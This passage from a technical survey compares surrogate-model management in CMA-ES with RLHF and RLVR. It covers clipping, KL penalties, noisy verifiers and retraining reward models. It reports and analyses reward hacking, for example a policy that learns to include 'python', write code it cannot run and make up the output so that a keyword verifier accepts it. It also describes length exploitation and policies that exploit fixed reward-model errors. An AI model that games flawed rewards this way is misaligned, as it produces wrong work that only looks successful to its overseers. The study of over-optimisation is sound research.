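Alternatively, the explicit penalty may itself widen the gap between proxy and gold reward. It favours changes that gain the most proxy reward per nat of KL, which may be the ones that exploit the reward model's errors most efficiently. This would fit Gao's finding that the penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL but not gold reward. Clipping, by contrast, does not reward keeping total KL low.

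Clipping can slow the growth of a rare response's probability more than a KL penalty does. As the heavy-tailed example showed, a KL penalty barely discourages raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1%. If the response were a single token and each batch could raise its probability by at most 20%, the same change would take 51 batches. The protection is weaker for long responses because clipping acts on each token separately. If all 100 tokens of a response become 20% more likely, the whole response becomes about 80 million times more likely.

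### Experiments that change the per-step limit

Çağatan and colleagues come closest to isolating the per-step limit. They replaced clipping with a smooth penalty,

ρA − |A|(ρ − 1)²/(2ε),

which is highest at the edge of PPO's permitted range and pulls ρ back if it goes further. They trained Llama-3 8B against a learned reward model, left all other settings unchanged, and compared the result with a clipped method called RLOO. They ran both methods with and without a KL penalty towards the reference policy. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses, the length-controlled score corrects for judges' preference for long answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

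| Training method | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 3.5% | 5.2% | 59.6 |
| Clipping, with KL penalty | 18.2% | 7.3% | 47.0 |
| Clipping, no KL penalty | 16.4% | 8.2% | 44.1 |
| Smooth penalty, with KL penalty | 17.1% | 11.3% | 55.6 |
| Smooth penalty, no KL penalty | 16.1% | 11.6% | 54.2 |

Responses grew longer under clipping but kept a stable length under the smooth penalty. Since a preference for length is a typical fixed error, the gentler per-step limit may have reduced the exploitation of fixed error. But proxy reward rose quickly and levelled off with clipping, while it climbed slowly throughout training with the smooth penalty, so the gentler runs may simply have stopped earlier on a similar path. Ruling this out would require comparing the policies at equal proxy reward or equal KL from the reference policy. The smooth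 penalty also changes how much each sample contributes to an update, so it may alter the direction of training as well as its speed.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) varied the learning rate and the clip range. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with reference summaries. Most runs used an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty towards a reference policy. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models quickly over-optimised. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. Tightening its clip range to 0.0001, two thousand times narrower than PPO's usual setting, did not prevent this. With a KL penalty towards the reference policy, training was stable at 10⁻⁶.

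The stable runs at 10⁻⁷ do not show that a low learning rate removes over-optimisation, because the policy may have moved less. With the same number of updates, a tenfold lower rate covers roughly a tenth of the distance, or a hundredth of the KL if the updates share a direction. The failures of the 2.8-billion-parameter model are more informative, though the entropy bonus makes them harder to interpret. The bonus rewards improbable text, which Çağatan and Akgün think contributed to the instability. They also ran each setting only once. Their runs with a KL penalty towards the reference policy give clearer evidence that small, steady updates were not enough to prevent over-optimisation. The divergence between successive policies stayed bounded even in runs that over-optimised after they weakened this penalty.

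Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, show that training can go very badly even with the usual per-step limits in place. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. After one pass through the data, its length-controlled win rate against its own starting point was 0.1%, where 50% would mean no change. When they kept the same learning rate but passed the rewards through a sigmoid function, which limits them to between 0 and 1, the win rate was 70.8%.

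No published experiment seems to vary only the policy's learning rate, clip range or batch size and report true reward against KL from the reference policy, except for a learning-rate sweep covered later alongside gradient regularisation. Such an experiment would show whether per-step limits change the reward-KL curve or only how fast training moves along it.

### Learning rates based on the SNR

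Language-model training does have a close relative of the rule in LRA-CMA-ES. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive the learning rate that minimises an upper bound on the final loss:

η = (1/L) × N·SNR/(1 + N·SNR).

N is the number of prompts in a batch, L is a limit on how fast the gradient can change, and SNR is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of the gradient estimate from a single response. With an SNR of 0.01, the learning rate is 39% of its maximum, 1/L, for a batch of 64 prompts and 84% for a batch of 512. The formula has the same form as the one derived earlier for CMA-ES.

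Huang and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The rule improved several training methods, including GRPO. Their theory also covers rewards from a reward model, but it treats that reward as the quantity to maximise, so any fixed error in the reward model would count as signal, as in the worked calculation. No published work seems to test an SNR-based learning rate with a learned reward model while measuring true reward separately.

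One baseline in the PPO experiments used an older method that is sometimes mistaken for this one. It adjusted the learning rate after every batch to keep the KL divergence of each update near a target, which holds the policy's speed of change constant regardless of the noise.

### Where the analogy with CMA-ES weakens

GRPO lies between the rank-based weights of CMA-ES and the raw rewards of REINFORCE, because dividing by the group's standard deviation limits any one response's advantage to √(G − 1) in a group of G. For 16 responses the limit is about 3.9, however large the error in the reward. But ranking is not always safer. Hüttenrauch and Neumann used raw scores in MORE because ranking noisy scores changes the objective, and MORE clearly outperformed rank-based methods on their simulated robot tasks.

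The learning rate also passes through another layer in neural networks. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. *MoLS* (2026) analyses how this shrinks the useful part of the update when the SNR is low. If the averages have settled, the useful part equals the learning rate times

√(SNR/(1 + SNR)),

where the SNR is that of the single weight. The factor is 0.71 at an SNR of 1 and 0.10 at an SNR of 0.01. Adam therefore already slows down somewhat in noise, but less than LRA-CMA-ES does. When the signal is weak and the noise grows tenfold, the useful part of Adam's update falls about tenfold, while the rule in LRA-CMA-ES cuts the learning rate itself about a hundredfold.

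CMA-ES learns the shape of its search distribution and can change its width independently of its mean. LRA-CMA-ES uses this to widen the search after lowering the learning rate. A policy has no separate setting for width, because the same weights determine both which responses are likely and how varied they are. An entropy bonus is a rough substitute, but the extra variety can include responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. In the experiments by Çağatan and Akgün, entropy tended to rise in the runs that over-optimised.

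Prompts add a source of variation that an ordinary CMA-ES problem lacks. For N prompts with G responses each, Huang and colleagues give the variance of the gradient estimate as

(H + (G − 1)C)/(NG),

where H is the variance from a single response and C is the covariance between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose H is 1, C is 0.2 and the budget is 512 responses. Eight prompts with 64 responses each give a variance of 0.027, while 64 prompts with eight responses each give 0.005. Increasing G alone can never reduce the variance below C/N, so "a larger population" can mean two different things in policy training. Some prompts also contribute nothing. As *SPEED-RL* (2025) points out, a prompt that the policy always answers correctly, or never does, has a gradient of exactly zero.

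CMA-ES and RLHF differ most in the role of the starting point. In CMA-ES it is usually a guess, and a good search may end far away. In RLHF the starting policy already writes fluent text, and the reward model is most reliable on responses like that policy's. Moving far from the starting policy is not harmful in itself, however. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained without a KL penalty did badly with an ordinary reward model but performed well with one fine-tuned to avoid overrating responses, despite a large KL divergence from the reference policy. A total limit is useful mainly because the reward model is unreliable on some responses, so a better reward model lets the policy move farther.

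## Reinforcement learning with verifiers that make mistakes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier instead of a reward model. The verifier compares the policy's answer with an answer key, or runs its code against tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers can corrupt the verifier and still measure true accuracy, so RLVR is well suited to comparing random and fixed error.

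The experiments broadly confirm that random errors slow training, while fixed errors that the policy can exploit may stop or reverse it. None of the experiments varied the learning rate, so the argument about its role is theoretical.

### False positives, false negatives and J

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Let FP be the share of wrong answers accepted and FN the share of right answers rejected. Then

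J = (1 − FN) − FP

is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information, and below 0 it favours wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

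### How the share of wrong answers changes

Do such errors only slow training, or can they change where it ends? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, answer with a model of GRPO on a single prompt. The policy answers wrongly with probability p. A right answer earns J more reward than a wrong one on average, and GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of a right answer is J/σ higher. The share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

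dp/dt = −η × (J/σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the ordinary gradient, as in the earlier example of long and short replies. The other converts a change in log-odds into a change in probability. The standard deviation is σ = √(a(1 − a)), where a = 1 − FN − Jp is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts.

Every factor except J is positive, so J alone decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. The learning rate η multiplies the whole expression and therefore sets only the pace. At p = 0.5 the equation gives:

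| FN | FP | J | σ | Rate of change of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.125η |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | −0.088η |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.36 | +0.018η |

With J = 0.7, training runs at about 70% of its speed with an error-free verifier. With J = −0.1, wrong answers become more common at any learning rate, and cutting the rate tenfold only spreads the same damage over ten times as many updates.

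This equation implies that more updates or a higher learning rate would make up for random verdicts, whereas LRA-CMA-ES lowers its learning rate when there is noise. They differ because the equation describes only the average update and omits the random variation around that average, which a lower rate reduces.

The pace depends on the type of verifier error as well as on J. Rad and colleagues suggest that a run with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a clean one, but solving their equation shows that the delay can be longer. Cutting p from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about 20/η updates with a clean verifier and 65/η with FN = 0.2 and FP = 0.1, where J = 0.7. Near the end almost all answers are right, so clean rewards hardly vary, and dividing by their small σ magnifies the remaining differences. False negatives keep σ at about 0.4, which prevents this magnification. With FN = 0 and FP =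 0.3, J is still 0.7, but the same reduction takes only 24/η updates.

Without a KL penalty, p approaches 0 whenever J is positive, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". With a penalty, training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the reference policy, and a smaller J weakens the push. Suppose the reference policy is wrong half the time and the penalty has a tenth of the reward's weight. By their equations, training then settles at about 7% wrong answers with a clean verifier and 14% with FN = 0.2 and FP = 0.1. Further training does not close this gap, and neither does a lower learning rate if it scales the reward and the penalty alike.

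### The coding experiment

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They used GRPO without a KL penalty for 1,410 updates and flipped verdicts at random, with a fresh draw for every answer. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. These are the averages of five runs per setting:

| J | FP | FN | Problems solved |
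|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose where J was positive, barely moved at J = 0 and collapsed at J = −0.1, as predicted. The experiment gives less evidence about the final outcome, because the runs at J = 0.3 had made less than half of the clean run's gain when they stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open whether those runs would have caught up.

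The factor σ may explain why false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. With 87% of answers wrong, σ is 0.44 in the run with only false positives and 0.19 in the run with only false negatives, so the equation predicts that the second run learns 2.3 times as fast at the start. It gained 3.2 points, against 1.8 for the first run. The comparison is rough because every problem has its own p.

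At J = −0.1, the equation predicts a decline at about 7% of the speed of clean learning, but training destroyed nearly all of the model's accuracy. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing policy wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and scored 0 even if they were on course to be right. If so, the experiment included a systematic error as well as the random errors it was meant to study.

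A real policy can still collapse when J is positive. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

### Fresh flips against wrong answer keys

Two later papers from 2026 have titles that flatly contradict each other. In the first, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers per prompt. In their main experiment they flipped all the test results for a prompt's whole group of answers at once, and made a new random draw each time the prompt came up. They then scored the policy with the correct tests on 90 other problems:

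| Share of groups flipped | Average late test score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. At a flip rate of 20%, each group's advantages are multiplied by −1 with probability 0.2 and by +1 otherwise, so the multiplier has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64. Each round of sampling covered 48 prompts. If all prompts contribute equally to the update, the average multiplier over a round has a standard deviation of only 0.12, so the combined update almost always points in the right direction.

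Flipping individual answers independently did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863, against 0.883 for whole-group flips and 0.884 for clean training. The independent-flip result comes from only two runs, but the model of Rad and colleagues suggests a reason for the difference. A whole-group flip leaves σ unchanged, so learning continues at a fraction J = 80% of the clean speed. Independent flips raise σ when most answers are right, and at p = 0.1 they cut learning to 62% of the clean speed.

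Some of this tolerance to noise may come from the model learning to finish its answers rather than to program better. Early answers often ran out of space before they reached any code, and Plesner and colleagues never flipped the −0.25 penalty for answers without a code block.

In the second paper, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key that included mistakes the model had made on the same problems. Each wrong answer stayed in the key whenever its problem came up. Zhu and Kang first removed the 16.4% of supposedly wrong answers that were actually right or otherwise unsafe to count as wrong. They argue that such answers had made earlier studies look too reassuring.

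With 10% wrong keys, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average across the benchmarks, and with 100% it fell by 9.8. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. With 50% wrong keys, five modified training algorithms ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training, about the same as ordinary GRPO. This was true even of one that corrects for noise and was given the true noise rate.

At low noise rates, the two papers' results are closer than you would expect from their titles. Plesner and colleagues estimate a loss of 0.6 points at 10% noise, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.0 to a gain of 1.8. The 1.5-point loss in Zhu and Kang's experiment lies well inside that interval. At 50%, the "good enough" kind of noise did far more damage than the "destructive" kind, but the two percentages measure different things. Flipping half of all groups leaves J = 0 on every problem, while getting half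 the answer keys wrong still leaves J = 1 on the problems with correct keys.

J therefore needs to be calculated separately for each problem. Where the answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer, so FN is 1 and J is −FP, which is negative if the policy sometimes gives the answer in the key. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the policy would learn right answers to some problems and wrong answers to others, and more updates would reinforce both. If verdicts are instead flipped at random, independently each time and at a rate below 50%, J stays positive on every problem.

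Training length also matters, but it cannot explain all the results. Rad and colleagues' slower runs might have caught up with more training, but Zhu and Kang's run with 100% wrong keys peaked around update 200 and then declined. With 50% wrong keys, scores on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, showed signs of collapse after 400 updates, while clean training still improved them.

The wrong keys also had a pattern that was easy to learn. When every key was wrong, the policy earned 149% more reward than one trained on the right keys, because the wrong keys matched mistakes it already tended to make. Gupta and Joshi resolve the disagreement between the two papers by noting that one studied random flips, while the other studied wrong labels that follow the model's own errors.

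That is probably most of the answer, but the experiments do not separate the effect of persistent errors from the effect of patterned ones. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as keys, which are persistent but have no such pattern, accuracy fell to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model's. J must have been close to 0 in that experiment, and the model of Rad and colleagues then predicts aimless drift rather than a collapse.

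Ordinary human mistakes can also harm training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five large models.

Some persistent errors do no harm, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false positives that occur naturally when a programming problem's tests are incomplete. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these errors inflated the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, and did not spread over 800 updates. A persistent error seems to do harm only if the policy can find and repeat it.

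### Errors that the policy learns to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random and fixed errors on one task, sums of several decimal numbers. The table shows how often Qwen3-1.7B was right at the first attempt after training with each verifier:

| Verifier | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% |
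| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

The fixed false negatives did little harm because the policy switched to another format. The two keywords had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. After opening with "Certainly", the policy usually did the sum properly. To include "python", it wrote code that it could not run and then made up the output.

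The keyword verifiers never rejected a right answer, so their false-negative rate was 0 and J, which was then 1 minus the false-positive rate, could not fall below 0. Yet accuracy collapsed when the keyword was "python". The model of Rad and colleagues does not allow for this, because it assumes that all wrong answers to a prompt are equally likely to be accepted, whereas here one kind of wrong answer always passed.

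Moya and colleagues handle such cases by splitting accepted answers into right ones and "hacks", which are wrong answers that pass. If acceptance rises from 80% to 90% while hacks rise from 25% to 40% of accepted answers, the reward goes up but right answers fall from 60% to 54% of all answers. In general, accuracy falls when the larger share of hacks removes more right answers than the higher acceptance rate adds.

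A verifier's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how training will turn out. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate climbed to nearly 100% by about update 50. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that only errors on one side of the right answer passed. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the outcome worse. How consistently the verifier rewarded an error mattered more. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was nearly as good as with a clean verifier.

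### From verifiers to reward models

A learned reward model gives graded scores, so J needs a counterpart. A natural choice is the average score of good responses minus the average score of bad ones, both taken over what the policy currently produces. Suppose each update multiplies every response's probability by exp(η × score) and rescales, as in MORE. For small steps, the share g of good responses then changes at the rate

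dg/dt = η × g(1 − g) × (average good score − average bad score).

As with a verifier, η determines the speed of learning and the gap in scores determines its direction. But the gap can change sign during training, even though the reward model stays the same.

For example, suppose 50% of the starting policy's responses are good and score 1, 49% are bad and score 0, and 1% are bad but score 3 because of an error in the reward model. The amount of training is η times the number of updates.

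| Amount of training | Good responses | Exploiting responses | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 3% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 66% | 10% | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 62% | 25% | −0.94 |
| 2 | 45% | 49% | −1.68 |
| 3 | 11% | 88% | −1.98 |

The gap reaches zero when the amount of training is about 1.07, and the share of good responses peaks there at 66%. As in the calculation with two optima, a lower learning rate only delays this point. Testing the reward model on the starting policy's responses would have given a healthy gap of 0.94.

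Plesner and colleagues may have seen this happen. In two further runs, they replaced the program that executed the tests with a language model that predicted the results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward kept rising while the true test score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871 and stayed there. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they ran each judge only once and measured the judge's reward and the true score on different problems.

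Egashira and colleagues tried using an error-free verifier for some of the updates, which brings in outside information, as new human comparisons would in RLHF. Using it for one update in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing the collapse seen with "python" required using it for one update in two.

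## Learned fitness models in evolutionary search, and their counterparts in RLHF

Egashira and colleagues repaired training by using an error-free verifier for some of the updates. Evolutionary computation, the field that includes CMA-ES, has used a similar idea for more than twenty years. Its practitioners often replace an objective that is slow to evaluate with a faster learned model, check some candidates on the real objective and refit the model. The closest equivalent in RLHF is to retrain the reward model on new human comparisons. A second approach trains several reward models and treats their disagreement as a warning, but this reveals only the errors that the models don't share.

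### False optima

Researchers in evolutionary computation call the objective the fitness function. *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) gives aerodynamic design as an example where fitness is slow to compute, since a single three-dimensional airflow simulation can take over ten hours on a high-performance computer. In art design and music composition, no formula for fitness exists, so a person has to judge the candidates. Because people tire quickly, some researchers trained a model of the person's opinions and used it in the search instead. These early models were similar to the reward models used in RLHF. Two of the systems that Jin cites never checked the model against the person's judgement after training it.

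Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) tested an evolution strategy with an approximate fitness function on two benchmark problems. They found that the strategy converged to the wrong solution if the model had false optima, which are optima of the model but not of the original function.

For example, suppose the aim is to minimise x³ − 3x for positive x, where the lowest value is −2, at x = 1. Fitting a quadratic through the function's values at 0, 0.25 and 0.5 gives 0.75x² − 3.125x. This model fits all three points exactly, but its lowest point is at x = 2.08, where it predicts −3.26. The true value there is 2.79, worse than at any of the three points. A search that follows the model downhill from these points passes the true optimum on its way to 2.08.

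Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, drew essentially the same distinction between random and fixed error two decades before the work on verifiers. They concluded that once a fitness model is built, only the true fitness function can correct its error.

### Checking candidates on the true objective

Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff introduced two ways of mixing true and approximate evaluations, which they called "evolution control". Individual-based control evaluates some candidates in each generation (one round of sampling and selection) on the true objective. Generation-based control evaluates every candidate on the true objective in some generations and uses only the model's scores in others. Both methods also use the new true evaluations to refit the model.

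Individual-based control can check either random candidates or those that the model ranks highest. In the example, a random check near the first three points would find almost no error, while checking the top-ranked candidate, x = 2.08, reveals an error of about 6. A new quadratic through the points at x = 0.25, 0.5 and 2.08 has its minimum at x = 0.83, where the true value is −1.92, so this one evaluation removes most of the damage.

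Jin reports that checking at a fixed frequency can make the search oscillate strongly, because the model's accuracy changes along the way. Bhattacharya (2013), in *Evolutionary Approaches to Expensive Optimisation*, still found no clear rule for choosing the share of candidates to check.

A simple option is to replace a model once searching with it stops improving the true score. Altarabichi, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2021), in *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection*, searched for the most useful input variables for a classifier. They scored candidates with classifiers trained on a small part of the data, and at fixed intervals re-evaluated the best candidate using all the data. When that true score stopped improving, the search switched to a model trained on more data. On average over 14 datasets, it reached near-optimal solutions three times faster than a search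 that always used the full data. The RLHF counterpart is to stop optimising against a reward model when the true reward stops improving, then continue with a better reward model.

### A CMA-ES variant that limits distance from the training data

Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2013), in *KL-based Control of the Learning Schedule for Surrogate Black-Box Optimization*, worked out a more precise rule for CMA-ES. An earlier algorithm had used each model for a certain number of iterations. They argued that a model's error depends instead on how far the search distribution has moved since the model's training, so their algorithm, KL-ACM-ES, limits the KL divergence. It works as follows:

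1. Run ordinary CMA-ES on the true objective and store the candidates with their values.
2. Train a model to put these candidates in the right order. The model learns from pairs of candidates, much as a reward model learns from pairs of responses.
3. Run CMA-ES on the model alone until the KL divergence from the distribution that produced the training data exceeds a threshold T.
4. Run CMA-ES on the true objective from the new distribution, and store the new candidates.
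5. Calculate the share of pairs among the new candidates that the old model put in the wrong order. Use it to reset T, train a new model on the new candidates, and return to step 3.

The threshold depends on E, a running average of the share of misordered pairs:

ln T = 6 × (0.45 − E)/0.45.

| Misordered pairs E | Threshold T (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 403 |
| 15% | 55 |
| 30% | 7.4 |
| 45% | 1 |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.5 |

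The larger thresholds are less extreme than they look, because in 20 dimensions, halving the width of the search distribution in every direction produces a divergence of 6.4 nats.

Loshchilov and colleagues also prove that moving from one distribution to another changes the share of misordered pairs by at most c√KL. They give c as about 2.35, which applies to KL in bits; in nats, c is about 2.83. √KL is also the distance d that Gao and colleagues used for gold reward. The bound is far too loose to be a practical limit, because guaranteeing that the error rises by no more than ten percentage points would require a KL below 0.00125 nats. Loshchilov and colleagues therefore set the threshold from measured errors instead.

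On the 20-dimensional Rosenbrock function, a long curved valley, KL-ACM-ES and its predecessor were 2.5 to 3 times as fast as CMA-ES without a model. KL-ACM-ES beat its predecessor by more than 20% there, but did worse on functions with many local optima.

Like a KL penalty towards the reference policy, KL-ACM-ES limits total distance, but it measures that distance from the latest training data and adjusts the limit according to the model's actual errors. A developer who picks a KL coefficient before training has no measurement of the reward model's errors during training to base it on.

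### Testing the model where the search is now

lq-CMA-ES, which Nikolaus Hansen introduced in 2019, tests its model in every generation. According to the CMA-ES project's code documentation, it evaluates at least one candidate per generation on the true objective and adds the result to the model's data. If the model ranks recent points in nearly the right order, it then scores the whole generation. Otherwise, the algorithm evaluates more candidates, bringing the total to 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and repeats the test.

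The model in lq-CMA-ES begins as a linear function and gains quadratic terms as data accumulate. In ten dimensions, a linear function has 11 coefficients and a full quadratic has 66, so the linear model is usable much sooner. *Landscape Analysis for Surrogate Models in the Evolutionary Black-Box Context* (2022) notes that an older variant always fitted the full quadratic. In an example run on the CMA-ES project's website, lq-CMA-ES minimised the ten-dimensional Rosenbrock function in 977 generations of ten candidates. It needed 1,177 true evaluations, compared with 9,770 if every candidate had been evaluated.

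The ranking test uses Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. *Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization* (2026) uses it to decide how many generations may run on a neural-network model alone:

| Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order | Generations on the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | At least 87.5% | 4 |
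| 0.60 to 0.75 | 80% to 87.5% | 3 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 72.5% to 80% | 1 |
| Below 0.45 | Below 72.5% | 0 |

In *Rank-based Linear-Quadratic Surrogate Assisted CMA-ES*, Gharafi, Hansen and colleagues (2025) also tried fitting the linear-quadratic model to the ranks themselves. They report that their first version usually beat plain CMA-ES but did not quite match lq-CMA-ES.

All these tests use candidates from around the current position of the search. The earlier worked example, with a true optimum at 1 and a proxy optimum at 3, shows why this matters. Draw two candidates from the search distribution, which has variance 1, and ask whether the proxy puts them in the right order:

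| Mean m | KL from the start (nats) | Pairs the proxy orders correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 26% |
| 2 | 2 | 16% |

The proxy tests very well at the start of the search, but it is no better than chance by the time the search reaches the true optimum, and beyond that it is usually wrong. A developer would need to repeat the test during the search to know when to stop.

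In the equivalent RLHF test, people compare pairs of responses from the current policy. With 400 comparisons, the reward model's measured accuracy would usually be within five percentage points of the true figure. Random mistakes by the raters pull the measured accuracy towards 50%, but a true accuracy of 50% is unaffected. If raters misreport one preference in five, an accuracy of 92% appears as 75%.

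The stopping point is less clear with many dimensions. A reward model that wrongly gives longer responses higher scores may still score accuracy and tone correctly, so it could order most pairs correctly even after true reward has begun to fall. Comparing the current policy's responses with those of an earlier checkpoint would be a more direct test.

### How accurate the model has to be

Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, measured how accurate a surrogate model must be for different kinds of evolution control. They simulated the model, rather than training one, by comparing candidates on the true function and reversing the result with a chosen probability. At an accuracy of 0.5, the comparison results were random.

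They tested three strategies on six functions in 10 and 30 dimensions, with a population of 40, a budget of 2,000 true evaluations and 21 runs per setting. Pre-selection evaluates a new candidate on the true function only if the model predicts that it is better than its parent. The individual-based strategy evaluates the 20 candidates that the model ranks highest in each generation. The generation-based strategy runs 30 generations on the model alone and then evaluates the best candidate.

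| Strategy | Accuracy range in which they recommend it | Effect of higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual-based | 0.50–0.56 | Little further gain above about 0.7 |
| Generation-based | 0.57–0.99 | Little further gain above about 0.8 |
| Pre-selection | 1.0 | Gains throughout the range |

When the model's predictions were random, the generation-based strategy did worse than a search without a model on five of the six 30-dimensional functions, while pre-selection did about as well as that search. Pre-selection is safer because a candidate enters the population only after a true evaluation confirms that it beats its parent. A wrong prediction can therefore waste an evaluation or discard a good candidate, but it cannot let in a bad one.

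Surprisingly, the best choice could be to run 30 generations on a model with an accuracy of only 0.57, probably because Hanawa and colleagues drew a new random error for every comparison. The model is therefore right 14 percentage points more often than it is wrong, everywhere in the search space and in every generation, so J from the last section is 0.14. Selection is weak but favours better candidates on average, and the errors can cancel over 30 generations.

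A trained model repeats its errors, so over 30 generations the search has time to exploit them. In the worked example with the proxy optimum at 3, searches with a learning rate of 0.05 reach 2.36 on average after 30 updates, well past the true optimum, even though the proxy was 92% accurate at the start. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that they kept accuracy constant across the search space, while in practice it varies. Their thresholds are therefore a guide to random error, and are probably too optimistic for long stretches of search on a trained model.

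### Retraining the reward model

The estimate by Gao and colleagues that k rounds of retraining add βd ln k to the gold reward follows directly from their formula for reinforcement learning. If k rounds share a distance d equally, each round covers d/k and earns

(d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)).

Adding up k such rounds gives

d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

which exceeds the result of a single round by βd ln k.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.5 again, and let the policy move a total distance of 7.39. With one reward model, this is far enough to lose everything it had gained:

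| Rounds | Distance per round | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 5.12 |

For comparison, the highest gold reward that one round could reach at any distance is 1.36.

Both assumptions behind the estimate are open to doubt. One is that α and β stay the same every round, but a policy that has already improved for three rounds may have less to gain in the fourth, just as Gao's larger policy gained less because it started better.

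The other is that distances add across rounds. This fits the growth of KL in their runs, but those runs used one reward model throughout, and a new reward model may push the policy in a different direction.

The formula also overstates the gain from very short rounds, because its slope is infinite at the start of each round, so an estimate for two rounds is more believable than one for fifty.

Retraining does not remove all error, even in the formula. Gao and colleagues point out that it leaves α unchanged, so it does not reduce the loss from selecting on independent errors. A human comparison is also further from a true evaluation than an airflow simulation is. If raters prefer answers that merely look thorough, every new reward model will learn that preference.

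### Disagreement between reward models

New comparisons cost money, so much research has looked for signs of reward-model error in the data that developers already have. One idea is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and score each response once with each model. The fixed error of model i on a response can be written as s + uᵢ, where s is common to all the models and uᵢ is specific to model i. The variance between the scores reveals the model-specific errors but not s, which shifts every score equally.

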